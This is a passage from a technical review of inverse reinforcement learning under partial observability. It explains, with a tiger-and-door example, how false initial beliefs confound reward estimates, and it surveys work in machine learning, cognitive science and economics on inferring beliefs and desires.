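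Suppose the demonstrator listens, hears the tiger on the right and opens the right-hand door anyway. In the first step, the learner uses the sound to update each candidate prior. A 0.95 probability that the tiger is on the left becomes 0.77, and a 0.5 probability becomes 0.15. For each prior, the learner then multiplies the probability that she would listen by the probability that she would open the right-hand door given the updated belief.

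| Prior for "left" | Tiger's reward | She listens | She then opens right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −100 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 |
| 0.95 | +8 | 0.240 | 0.747 | 0.179 |
| 0.5 | −100 | 1.000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | +8 | 0.270 | 0.198 | 0.053 |

The probability that the demonstrator's prior is 0.95 is now 89%, and the probability that the tiger's reward is −100 is 54%. She went against the sound, which showed that she had other information.

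### How to treat the observations

The calculation above takes the sounds as given, but a learner could also include the probability of the sounds, as Makino and Takeuchi (2012) do in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*. They split the probability of a record into an action term, for the expert's choices given her observations, and an observation term, for her observations given her actions. As in Choi and Kim's method, b0 is both the expert's prior and the starting distribution, which is consistent with Makino and Takeuchi's assumption that the expert knows the true model of the environment.

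If her prior may be false, the observation term should use the starting distribution and the action term should use b0. Using b0 for both pulls the estimate of her prior towards the real frequencies. In the last example, a sound from the right has a probability of 0.185 if b0 is 0.95 and 0.5 if b0 is 0.5. Including those probabilities would lower the probability of a 0.95 prior from 89% to 76%, although the sound's direction is not evidence of what she believed beforehand. The effect grows with the data. If a learner records 50 sounds from each side, the observation term alone favours a prior of 0.5 over 0.95 by nearly 100 billion to one.

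Sometimes the learner did not record the observations at all. An experimenter may know where the tiger was and what the demonstrator did, but not what she heard. The learner then has to consider every sequence of sounds she might have heard and weight each one by its real probability:

P(actions | b0, R) = Σ P(observations | the world) × P(actions | observations, b0, R)

If the learner doesn't know where the tiger was either, it also has to sum over the two doors, weighted by the starting distribution. The number of possible sequences becomes enormous when there are many sounds. But in the door problem, her belief depends only on how many more sounds came from one side than the other, so a program can track that difference instead of listing every sequence.

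Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow acknowledge in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* that the sum would be ideal, but they replace each missing observation with its most probable value.

The door problem shows how this shortcut can fail. Suppose the tiger is on the left and the demonstrator, whose prior is known to be 0.5, listens and then opens the left-hand door. The shortcut uses only the most probable sound, which comes from the left. Almost nobody who feared the tiger would open the left-hand door after hearing that, so the shortcut makes a reward of +8 practically certain. The full sum includes the 15% chance that the sound was misleading, and it gives −100 a probability of 66%. The shortcut probably causes much smaller errors in the navigation task that Daptardar and colleagues study, because the noise there is continuous and a typical observation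 is close to the most probable one.

### The cost of solving for every candidate

Solving the decision problem is usually the expensive step. If the learner solves it over the whole belief space, it can reuse the solution for every b0, because b0 only sets the belief from which the updates begin. Makino and Takeuchi describe the standard form of such a solution, in which the value of each action is the highest of a set of straight lines or, with more than two states, flat surfaces. At the true rewards, three lines give the value of listening for any probability p that the tiger is on the left:

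- −7.5, if she will follow the sound
- 110p − 101, if she will open the right-hand door whatever she hears
- 9 − 110p, if she will open the left-hand door whatever she hears.

Many solvers save time by considering only the beliefs the agent could reach from a given b0. In the door problem, the beliefs reachable from 0.5 are 0.5, 0.85 and 0.15, and only the first line matters for listening. If a learner reuses that solution for a prior of 0.95, it will value listening at −7.5 instead of 3.5. It will then predict that she almost always opens the right-hand door at once, when the correct figure is 73%. To avoid this error, the learner may have to rerun the solver for each candidate prior.

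Makino and Takeuchi use a solver of this kind, called SARSOP, and run it for every set of parameters they try. In *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2021), Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar instead compute values on a grid that covers the whole belief space, with a resolution of 100 along each dimension, and interpolate between the points. This grid works for any initial belief but becomes too large when there are many hidden states. Daptardar and colleagues train neural networks on many settings of both the reward and the dynamics, with those parameters as inputs to the policy. They can then search for the parameters that fit an agent without solving a new decision problem each time.

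The search is also difficult, because changing b0 changes every later belief, and changing the reward or the dynamics changes the best policy. Makino and Takeuchi therefore use a search method that needs no gradients, and say that it may stop at a local optimum. Their alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples plausible parameter values by proposing small changes and accepting or rejecting each based on how well it fits. With enough computing time, it can approximate the full posterior to any accuracy, but it also has to solve the problem for every proposal.

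In *Inverse POMDP*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) divide the belief into a limited number of levels and assume that the agent uses softmax choice both when it plans and when it acts. This lets them calculate the gradient exactly.

### Beliefs about the start and beliefs about the rules

The demonstrator's initial belief is easy to confuse with her believed dynamics, which are her assumptions about how states change and how reliable the observations are.

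In the door problem, a demonstrator could start at 0.5 but wrongly think the sound is 95% reliable. One sound from the left would then make her 95% sure the tiger is there, the same belief the other demonstrator got from her tip. The two demonstrators are easy to tell apart before the first sound, when one is undecided and the other is confident. They also diverge later, because a wrong prior shifts the log odds once, by a fixed amount, while a wrong view of the sound's reliability distorts every update. With a method that estimates only the believed dynamics, a tip can therefore look like excessive trust in the sound.

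### Learning from an expert who knows the environment

Makino and Takeuchi wanted to save designers from specifying a POMDP by hand. Earlier methods estimated the environment from how it responded to actions. Makino and Takeuchi argued that an expert's choice of actions gives further information, because it depends on what she knows about the environment.

They tested this on the standard Tiger benchmark with four unknowns: the probability that the tiger starts on the left, the accuracy of the sound on each side, and the tiger's reward. They simulated 100 demonstrations, each with 100 steps and an average of 22 episodes. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes. Each cell in the last two columns shows results for two versions of the method.

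| Parameter | True value | Error using the environment's responses only | Error using the expert's actions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the tiger starts on the left | 0.6 | 0.143 and 0.091 | 0.057 and 0.059 |
| Accuracy of the sound, tiger on the left | 0.85 | 0.189 and 0.145 | 0.047 and 0.048 |
| Accuracy of the sound, tiger on the right | 0.85 | 0.241 and 0.170 | 0.057 and 0.061 |
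| Tiger's reward | −100 | Cannot be estimated | 19.4 and 22.3 |

The expert's actions clearly helped. The methods that ignored them did about as well as always guessing 0.5 for the starting probability, which would have given an error of 0.1. The estimates of the tiger's reward averaged about −86 and −82, milder than the true value, partly because the learner began with a guess centred on −50. Policies based on the estimates earned an average of 1.04 and 1.09 per step, compared with 1.15 for the expert's policy.

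Makino and Takeuchi's experiment infers b0 and the reward jointly, but only for a calibrated expert. The expert knew that the tiger started on the left 60% of the time, so both terms of the likelihood favored the same value of b0. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would recover a false belief. Makino and Takeuchi also fixed the rewards for the treasure at 10 and for listening at −1, and used a single reward for the tiger behind either door. These constraints rule out the rescaling that would otherwise make the prior and the reward inseparable.

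Makino and Takeuchi's other experiment shows how much computation this approach can require. They modelled a ticket machine that has to work out a customer's route from unreliable speech recognition, with 192 hidden states and 15 unknown parameters, four of which set the initial probability of each route. Monte Carlo sampling took too much computing power, so they used the local search and gave the solver 40 seconds for each candidate. The learned policies did significantly better than those based only on the environment's responses, but they did not match the expert. They suspect that the short time limit made the likelihoods inaccurate.

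They also describe a way to plan without settling on one estimate. They draw a sample of plausible parameter settings and add the setting's index to the hidden state. The agent initially treats every sampled setting as equally likely and learns which one fits as it acts.

### Inverse POMDPs and inverse rational control

Neuroscientists want these estimates for a different reason. If they know what an animal believes at each moment, they can look for the brain activity that represents that belief. An animal in an experiment may misunderstand the task, so Wu and colleagues assume that it acts sensibly given its own model of the world, whether or not that model is right.

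One experiment simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the animal has to travel to a box and press a button to find out whether it has food. The learner received 5,000 steps of the animal's actions and observations. It treated the animal's beliefs as hidden variables and used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden variables and improving the parameters. The reward for food was fixed at 1 to set the scale.

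| Parameter of the animal's model | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that food appears (box 1, box 2) | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.123, 0.126 |
| Chance per step that food disappears (box 1, box 2) | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.008, 0.012 |
| Reward for grooming in the middle | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| Reward for travelling | −0.2 | −0.208 |
| Reward for pressing the button | −0.3 | −0.442 |

The estimated penalty for pressing the button is almost 50% too large, and most of the others are off by about a quarter. Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to limited data. An agent with the estimated parameters still behaved much like the original, with similar proportions of each action and similar intervals between button presses. These results come from one simulated animal, so they don't show how much the errors vary.

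The initial belief, b0, is not among the parameters. Its effect shrinks by 11% per step while the animal leaves a box alone, halving about every six steps. Pressing the button removes the effect completely, because the animal then knows that the box is empty. The design therefore could not have estimated b0 well, but a wrong b0 would have affected only a small part of the 5,000 steps.

Daptardar and colleagues extended this approach to continuous movement. In their task, a simulated agent briefly sees a target, then has to steer to where it thinks the target is and stop. It loses track of its own position as it moves, so it has to act on a belief. Their method allows for both unknown rewards and unknown dynamics, though they note that estimating both is generally ill-posed unless the analyst constrains the model enough. The parameters they describe for their two tests are how far each command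 moves the agent and how much random error it expects in its movement. In the one-dimensional test, the true values fell within the 95% confidence intervals in almost all cases. In the two-dimensional test, the reconstructed beliefs also closely matched the agent's real ones.

They estimate the rewards, transitions and observations, but not b0. The probability of the starting state appears in their likelihood, but it doesn't depend on the estimated parameters, so it doesn't affect the result. The agent also sees the target briefly at the start of every trial, which gives it a fairly definite initial belief. Leaving out b0 would matter much more in the door problem, where the initial belief can come from a tip that nobody else heard. Both papers use only simulated agents, although their methods are designed for experiments with real animals.

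### Methods for clinical decisions

Doctors are a harder case, because a patient's record is often short and the doctor may know things that the record leaves out. Jarrett and colleagues propose a general framework in which the analyst decides which parts of a decision-maker to fix and which to estimate. Ordinary IRL fixes everything except the reward. In their main example they do the opposite and fix the reward, then estimate three traits: how consistently the person picks the best action, how optimistic she is about what tests can tell her, and how readily she adapts her beliefs to evidence. The initial belief is an input. (Their "belief prior" is something else, a reference point for measuring how surprising a new belief is.)

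One simulation by Jarrett and colleagues shows how errors in belief can distort the estimated reward. A doctor can keep testing a patient at a penalty of 1 per test, or stop and make a diagnosis worth 10 if it is right and −36 if it is wrong. Two simulated doctors stop after two positive tests, when an unbiased doctor would wait for three. One overreacts to the tests, while the other interprets them correctly but needs less evidence before she stops. Jarrett and colleagues applied ordinary Bayesian IRL, which assumes that both doctors are unbiased. The true ratio of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis to the reward for a right one is 3.6, but the estimates were 2.7 and 2.6. IRL therefore underestimated how much both doctors cared about mistakes and could not distinguish between them. Jarrett and colleagues' own method could distinguish between them because it was given the correct reward.

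The error has the same form as the one in the door problem, where a confident demonstrator looks indifferent to tigers, but something other than the initial belief made these doctors stop early.

*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) comes closest of these methods to estimating a false prior, but it does not estimate a reward. It estimates a doctor's initial belief, her believed dynamics and her decision boundaries, which are the beliefs at which she switches from one action to another. In the door problem, one boundary is at 0.84, where a demonstrator with the stated rewards switches from listening to opening the right-hand door. Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues chose boundaries over rewards partly because boundaries are easier to interpret and partly because they found it computationally intractable to optimise a reward together with all the unknown beliefs.

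An analyst could try to work out the reward from the boundaries afterwards, but small errors in the boundaries would change the result a great deal. At the boundary of 0.841, the rewards for the treasure and the tiger differ by 110 times the penalty for listening. An estimate of the boundary that is 0.005 too low gives 71 times the penalty, and one that is 0.005 too high gives 244 times.

Hüyük and colleagues tested whether their method could recover false beliefs by simulating a doctor who thought that a test missed fewer cases than it did. They compared it with several others, including one based on Makino and Takeuchi's approach, which assumes that the doctor's model of the world is correct. The error in the reconstructed beliefs, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.004 for their method and 0.085 for the one based on Makino and Takeuchi's. The two methods differed much less in predicting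 when the doctor would stop testing, with errors of 2.1 and 3.1. A learner can therefore predict someone's actions fairly well while being badly wrong about their beliefs.

In this experiment, the doctor had a false belief about the accuracy of the test but a neutral initial belief. The score adds up the errors, which are never negative, over all steps. When the score included the first step, the estimated prior was typically within about 4 percentage points of the true one. That is a good result, but it is again for a prior that matched the world.

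A false prior would be harder to recover. If the hidden state is static, moving the decision boundaries can almost hide a change in the prior. A demonstrator who starts at 0.9 and opens the right-hand door once she is 84% sure behaves much like one who starts at 0.5 and opens it once she is 37% sure. The exact pattern of her mistakes could distinguish the two priors. Hüyük and colleagues' likelihood also includes an observation term that could distinguish them, but it uses the same initial belief and so favours whichever prior matches the real frequencies. This pulls the estimate towards reality, although they say explicitly that the doctor's beliefs may differ from it.

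Hüyük and colleagues and Jarrett and colleagues both applied their methods to records of 1,737 patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, who had check-ups every six months. At each visit, the doctor chose whether to order an MRI scan. Hüyük and colleagues concluded that 6.5% of patients appeared to have been diagnosed late and that 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary. All nine clinicians they consulted preferred the reconstructed beliefs to a plain list of actions and results, and seven of them preferred decision boundaries to rewards. Jarrett and colleagues found that doctors seemed less optimistic with patients who were over 75, female or carriers of a genetic risk factor, which fits medical knowledge about who is at risk.

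Nobody knows what these doctors believed, so the data cannot confirm either set of conclusions. Predictive accuracy also does not show which set is correct. Jarrett and colleagues compared six models with different assumptions about the doctors' beliefs and goals, and all six scored between 0.77 and 0.81 on one standard measure of how well they predicted scans.

The initial belief could matter a lot here because the typical patient had only three consecutive visits after Jarrett and colleagues removed incomplete records. Hüyük and colleagues estimate one initial belief for all patients, but a doctor may have read a referral letter or spoken to the family before the first visit. If she had good reason to think a patient was healthy, skipping the first scan would be sensible, but the method might count it as a delay.

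### What remains to be combined

| Method | Reward | Believed dynamics | Initial belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makino and Takeuchi | Estimated | Estimated, assumed correct | Estimated, assumed to match the starting distribution |
| Wu and colleagues | Estimated | Estimated, may be false | Not estimated |
| Daptardar and colleagues | Can be estimated | Estimated, may be false | Not estimated |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Fixed by the analyst | Biases estimated | Given |
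| Hüyük and colleagues | Replaced by decision boundaries | Estimated, may be false | Estimated, may be false |

None of these methods estimates a reward together with an initial belief that may be false. Chang and colleagues' estimator for bus engines doesn't either, because it assumes the operator's beliefs are calibrated. Evans and colleagues infer both, and so do some psychologists' models of how people understand one another, but in much smaller problems.

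No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate b0 itself together with the reward, although one may exist. *MA-UITD* (2026) estimates the beliefs of several interacting agents from recordings of their behaviour, then uses those estimates to infer each agent's reward. The paper lists inferring each agent's beliefs and reward jointly as future work.

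## What do models of how people infer beliefs and desires show?

Since at least 2011, psychologists have been estimating initial beliefs and rewards together to explain how people infer what someone else believes and wants from her actions, an ability called theory of mind. Their models have the same ambiguity as IRL, but unlike most of the methods in the previous section, they include an explicit hyperprior on b0. However, psychologists usually judge a model by whether its conclusions match people's, and people's conclusions may be wrong.

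### The food trucks

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, showed people short animations of a hungry student who leaves his office to look for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot, which may hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers tend to conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find it in the far spot, although the Mexican truck never appears.

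The model treats the student as a demonstrator in a POMDP whose static hidden state is what is in the far spot. Each step gives him a reward of −1, and eating at a truck gives him a reward that depends only on the truck. He updates his belief by Bayes' rule from whatever is in his line of sight and chooses actions by softmax. The reward for each truck can take seven evenly spaced values from −20 to 100, which makes 343 combinations. His initial belief about the far spot can take any value on an evenly spaced grid. This is roughly a uniform hyperprior over initial beliefs, so it includes the possibility that he is nearly certain of something false. The model then weights every pair of initial belief and reward combination by the joint likelihood described earlier.

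Baker and colleagues point out that many pairs of beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour. Their example is Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book badly. If he is carrying a book that is due the next day, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the drop box.

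Some numbers show how the model chooses between such explanations. Suppose that checking the far spot adds 10 steps to the student's walk if he eats there and 20 if he has to come back. Let p be his initial probability that the Mexican truck is there, and let D be how much more he would enjoy it than the Korean one. If he likes the Lebanese truck least, checking is worthwhile when

D > 20/p − 10

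A student who is 90% sure of finding the Mexican truck will make the detour only if D is more than about 12. At 50% D must be more than 30, and at 20% more than 90. The detour alone therefore doesn't show whether he is confident or is doubtful but has a strong craving. But the rewards in the model differ by at most 120, so many more values of D fit a confident student, and the uniform hyperprior makes confidence the more probable explanation. If the rewards could go up to 1,000, the two explanations would be almost equally probable. The model's conclusion about his belief therefore depends partly on the limits that the analyst set for his rewards.

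### The fully informed model and the fit to people's ratings

Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before he set off. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and two simpler ones. One simpler model assumes that the student knows where every truck is, which is the true-state default. The other gives him an initial belief that never changes.

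*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives a longer analysis with different comparison models. One assumes that walking takes no effort. Another has no model of the student's mind and predicts the ratings from his movements towards or away from each truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

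| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows the true state | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Student never updates his belief | 0.61 | 0.39 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Walking costs nothing | Not tested | Not tested | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | Not tested | Not tested | 0.62 | 0.77 |

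The fully informed model fits the belief ratings badly partly because it is built so that the student always knows what is in the far spot. The poor fit still shows that viewers weren't simply reporting what was really there.

The model's fit on desires is more informative about the true-state default. The model does reasonably well on direct paths, because people usually walk towards what they want. But it can't explain the detour, since a student who knew that the Lebanese truck was behind the building, and liked it less than the Korean one, would have no reason to go and look. The Mexican truck is also absent from every scenario, so a fully informed student would never act on his liking for it. The model therefore can't learn how much he likes that truck, although viewers rate it highest after he checks the far spot and turns back.

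The two columns of results for the full model are probably not independent. The 2017 results appear to be a new analysis of the 2011 ratings, since both experiments have the same design, the same 78 scenarios and the same numbers of male and female participants. The 2011 analysis used only the 54 scenarios in which the student finishes his walk, because the others had confused many participants. The 2017 analysis used 73, leaving out five paths that no rational student would take, and tested each model on scenarios not used to fit it.

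The high correlation for desires comes mostly from large differences between seven types of scenario, such as going straight to the Korean truck or checking the far spot first. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the full model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no relation to the desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). For beliefs, the partial correlation was 0.28, so the model captured some of the variation within types.

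The movement cues predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but only with ten fitted weights, and their predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside each. Even so, the belief ratings alone would not show that viewers were reasoning about the student's mind. Only the full model predicted both beliefs and desires well, which is better evidence that they were.

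In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues told 176 people which of three food carts someone preferred, but hid the carts. Participants had to infer each cart's location from his path, knowing that his two favourites might be closed. The full model gave equal weight to all 24 possible arrangements and to every initial belief he might have had. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the fully informed model. The experiment shows that people use someone's search as evidence of what he has seen, but it doesn't test whether they can separate a belief from a reward, because they already knew his preferences.

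Baker and colleagues suggest a shortcut that people could use in the first experiment. They could start by assuming that the student has a uniform belief, infer his desires from the whole path, and then use those desires to infer his initial belief. The paper doesn't claim that people consider every combination of belief and desire at once.

In the door problem, this shortcut would start with the uniform default and keep the error it causes. The demonstrator with the tip-off opens the right-hand door at once, so in the first step the observer infers that she finds the tiger nearly as good as the treasure. With that reward, she would skip listening for the sound whatever her prior was, so in the second step the observer learns only that she thought the tiger was more likely to be on the left. The observer would have to alternate between the two steps several times to move away from the first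 guess.

### Ignorance or temptation

Someone who takes a strange route may not know the neighbourhood, or she may be trying to avoid something she finds hard to resist. Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for both. It includes an agent's beliefs, preferences and noise level, as well as how strongly she discounts delayed rewards and whether she foresees the effects of that discounting.

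The discounting is hyperbolic, so a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the strength of the discount. A person who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the 30th day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Evans and colleagues call this time inconsistency. A "Naive" agent doesn't expect to change her mind, while a "Sophisticated" agent expects it and plans around it.

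If b is her belief after her latest observation, the value of action a at delay d is

value(a) = Σₛ b(s) × [ U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + expected value of her next choice at delay d + 1 ]

The two types differ in how they predict their next choice. The Naive agent assumes she will still discount as she does now, so she predicts that choice with a delay of d + 1. The Sophisticated agent knows the choice will be immediate by then, so she predicts it with a delay of 0.

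The learner's prior treats the agent's traits as independent and is uniform over a bounded range for each one. The hyperprior on her beliefs is therefore uniform and independent of her preferences. This rules out wishful thinking, in which wanting a shop to be open makes her more likely to believe that it is.

The scenarios take place on a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. The shortest route to the café passes the farther donut branch. Alice takes this route and stops at the branch for a donut. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the branch and reaches the café.

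If the learner assumes that both women know the area, Alice's route is hard to explain. If she had simply wanted a donut, she would have gone to the nearer branch. Under the model, she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she prefers the café, but not enough to resist the donuts when she passed them. Beth's longer route suggests that she foresaw the same temptation and avoided it.

These conclusions depend on what Alice and Beth knew. If Alice didn't know that the nearer branch was open, her route fits someone who wanted a donut all along, which is the opposite preference. Beth took the roundabout route in the earlier example of the closed noodle shop. If she may not have known that the shop was closed, the model must also include the possibility that she set out for noodles and settled for the café. A single path isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the model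 assigns some probability to each.

In a third example, the same person makes three trips and chooses the donut store on two of them. The model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because temptation explains the donut trips. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the café trip as a mistake. This result does not depend on ignorance.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same behaviour.

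| Experiment | Participants | What they did | Result | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | Rated four explanations, knowing that the agent had accurate beliefs | Giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, scored highest | Time inconsistency |
| 2 | 31 for Alice's route, 40 for Beth's | Wrote their own explanations, without knowing what the agent believed | False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation | Ignorance |
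| 3 | 50 | Judged the person's preference from three trips | 54% thought she preferred the café | Time inconsistency |

The second experiment matters most for b0. Some participants suggested that the person on Alice's route didn't know about the nearer donut store, and others that the person on Beth's route had expected the noodle shop to be open. Evans and colleagues translated these explanations into conditions on the prior. They represented "did not know the store was open" as a probability below 0.15 that it was open, and "falsely believed the shop was open" as a probability above 0.85. The model's three best explanations of each route matched the participants'.

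The first two experiments differed in several ways, so comparing them does not establish that people turn to false beliefs as soon as nobody rules them out. Participants in the first had already watched the person choose the café on two earlier trips, and they rated explanations from a list instead of writing their own. In the second, the two donut branches could also differ in quality. The third experiment provides even weaker evidence, since its reported margin of error is 7 percentage points and the 54% result could easily reflect an even split.

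Evans notes in *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* that inference becomes harder even when someone's beliefs only might be inaccurate. Even if Alice knows the area perfectly well, a learner who isn't sure of that still has to consider that she may have wanted a donut from the start.

### What young children expect

Children seem to take account of what someone knows before they can reason about it formally. In *Beliefs about desires*, Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues ran four experiments with four- and five-year-olds. In the experiment on stable choices, an experimenter introduced two puppets and two unfamiliar fruits, rambutans and African cucumbers. One puppet knew what both fruits tasted like, and the other had never seen them. Both puppets chose the same fruit and took a bite, and then one asked for the other fruit instead. When asked which puppet had changed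 its mind, 15 of 16 children picked the one that was new to the fruits.

The other experiments varied the clue and the question, with 16 children in each group.

| What the children learned | What they had to infer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which puppet knew the fruits | Which puppet said "Yum!" after tasting | 16 of 16 |
| Which puppet knew the fruits | Which puppet changed its mind | 15 of 16 |
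| Which puppet said "Yum!" and which said "Yuck!" | Which puppet had not known the taste | 12 of 16, and 12 of 16 in a repeat |
| Which puppet changed its mind | Which puppet had not known the taste | 13 of 16 |

Inferring behaviour from knowledge was easier, with 31 of 32 answers correct. Inferring knowledge from behaviour, which is closer to what an IRL learner has to do, had 37 of 48 correct. This is well above chance, but the groups were small.

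The naive puppet knows where the fruit is but not whether it will like it. In a POMDP, the hidden state would be how much the puppet likes rambutans, and eating one would reveal it. Its first choice then shows only what it expected to like. Evans's thesis draws a related distinction between actual preferences and informed preferences, which are roughly what someone would want if she knew the relevant facts. The demonstrator in the door problem knows how bad a tiger is but not where it is, so the puppet experiments don't show that children would interpret her correctly. *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, by Richardson, Baker and colleagues, studies how people come to infer beliefs and desires from a path, which is closer to the food-truck task.

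Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the results on changing one's mind. Children may think that a naive puppet enjoys trying new things. They would then attribute its switch to its reward rather than to a wrong first guess, much as a learner can mistake a demonstrator's need to listen for a fondness for listening.

### Hyperpriors in newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies the same approach to larger problems and makes different assumptions about initial beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers an agent's goal g and beliefs from her actions. Its prior has three parts:

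P(g) × P(s0) × P(b0 | s0)

The first is the prior over goals, the second is the prior over the world's true starting state, and the third is the hyperprior. The hyperprior depends on the true starting state, so the learner can assume that people are more likely to believe things that are true. It becomes the true-state default if it gives the correct belief a probability of 1, and if it doesn't depend on the true state, the learner assumes that people's beliefs are unrelated to the facts.

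This would help with the daily tips in the door problem, which are right 95% of the time. A learner that can look up the tiger's position could assume the demonstrator's prior favours the correct side in 95% of episodes and the wrong side in 5%. It could then explain how often she finds the treasure without listening, which a learner that assumes she knew nothing cannot. But the analyst still has to choose the 95% figure, and setting it too high brings back the errors of the true-state default.

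Two features would limit the model here. The agent plans from a single state she believes is the real one, so she would never see a reason to listen for the tiger. Each new belief depends on the current state, not the previous belief, so b0 directly affects only her first action.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also infers goals and beliefs together, combining the likelihood of the actions with prior probabilities. It keeps the problem manageable by giving each object its own probability distribution over possible locations, so it cannot represent an initial belief that one object's location depends on another's. Suppose the demonstrator thinks the tiger and the treasure each have a 50% chance of being behind the left door. If the learner treats those beliefs as independent, it will infer that she sees a 25% chance of both being there, although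 she knows this is impossible.

*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) instead trains a model to infer several connected beliefs from observations and actions. It treats this as an unsupervised problem because, in realistic settings, there is often no record of what people believed as events unfolded. A joint model of belief and reward has the same difficulty, since nobody can check its estimate of b0 directly.

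Researchers also disagree about how much of someone's mind an observer needs to represent. Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026) compare full belief representation with factive mindreading, in which an observer tracks what someone knows but doesn't represent false beliefs. They find that the simpler strategy is enough in one simple setting, and separately examine the value of representing beliefs when learning from others. Recovering a reward is more demanding than serving an observer's purposes, and a factive observer could not describe a demonstrator who is 95% sure of the wrong door.

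### Agreement with people is not recovery of the reward

In the food-truck study, the hungry student is a triangle on a screen, and Baker and colleagues chose his paths to cover different combinations of starting points, buildings and trucks. He therefore has no real desire for Mexican food that a model could recover. The correlation of 0.91 measures agreement with 16 viewers, so it is good evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but it can't show that their interpretation would be correct for a real student.

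People may also share a model's mistakes. Baker and colleagues warn that observers might assume others are rational in settings where they aren't. A model that makes the same assumption would match the observers' judgments closely but be wrong about the person they were watching. The same could happen with a prior. If viewers saw the demonstrator open the right-hand door without knowing about the tip-off, many might decide that she wasn't afraid of tigers. A learner using the default uniform prior would reach the same conclusion, so it would match the viewers' judgments better than a learner that had recovered her true reward.

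Evans and colleagues use human judges on the assumption that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations. This assumption is reasonable for choosing a place to eat, but less convincing for clinical decisions or other specialised work, where the observer may not know what the expert knew. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for future research.

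Even the ratings may not measure quite what a learner needs. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) investigates whether people attribute beliefs according to how well those beliefs explain someone's behaviour. Its participants watch a player search for a key and then rank statements about what the player believes. If people favour explanatory beliefs, a high rating may not mean a high probability. For example, "she thought the tiger was on the left" is a much better explanation for the demonstrator opening the right-hand door than "she thought there were two doors", although the second statement is more certain.

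*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) comes closer to a test of accuracy because the experimenters set the agents' goals. In one animation, an agent wants a red gem but wastes a key and can no longer reach it. Participants recognised the true goal, while a standard softmax model shifted towards a yellow gem that the agent could still get. Participants had a reason to be accurate because they earned money for the probability they gave to the true goal.

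That example shows people doing better than a common IRL assumption, but the agent's mistake was poor planning rather than a false initial belief. The study also excluded participants who scored too low, which makes the remaining judges look more accurate than people in general. Its main comparison is still between the models and the judges.

An experimenter could test estimates of b0 by giving real people the door problem. The experimenter would pay them according to what they found, give some of them a tip of known reliability, and ask them before they chose how sure they were. The learner would see only their actions and the sounds. The experimenter could then compare the learner's estimates with the payments and the stated beliefs. Human observers could attempt the same task, to show whether learners that agree with human observers are more accurate.

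## What have economists found when they stopped assuming correct beliefs?

Economists mostly study choices made outside the laboratory, about work, saving and shopping. They try to infer the reward behind those choices to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. Their main tool is dynamic discrete choice, the econometric counterpart of IRL. Rawat and Rust show that, under the usual assumptions, its equations for future value are the same as those of maximum causal entropy IRL, which Djeumou and colleagues adapted to hidden states.

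These models usually assume rational expectations, which is what economists call the calibrated default. In most of them the person can see the current state, so the assumption concerns her knowledge of how the state changes rather than her beliefs about how likely each state was at the start. Models of shoppers who are unsure of a product's quality are closer to the case of an unknown b0.

### Counting the unknowns

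Rawat and Rust explain the appeal of rational expectations by counting. With |S| visible states and |A| actions, the analyst wants to know

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

numbers. The 1 is the discount factor, the middle term covers the rewards once the analyst has fixed the reward of one action in each state, and the last term covers the person's beliefs about where each action leads. Behaviour supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers, the probabilities of each choice in each state.

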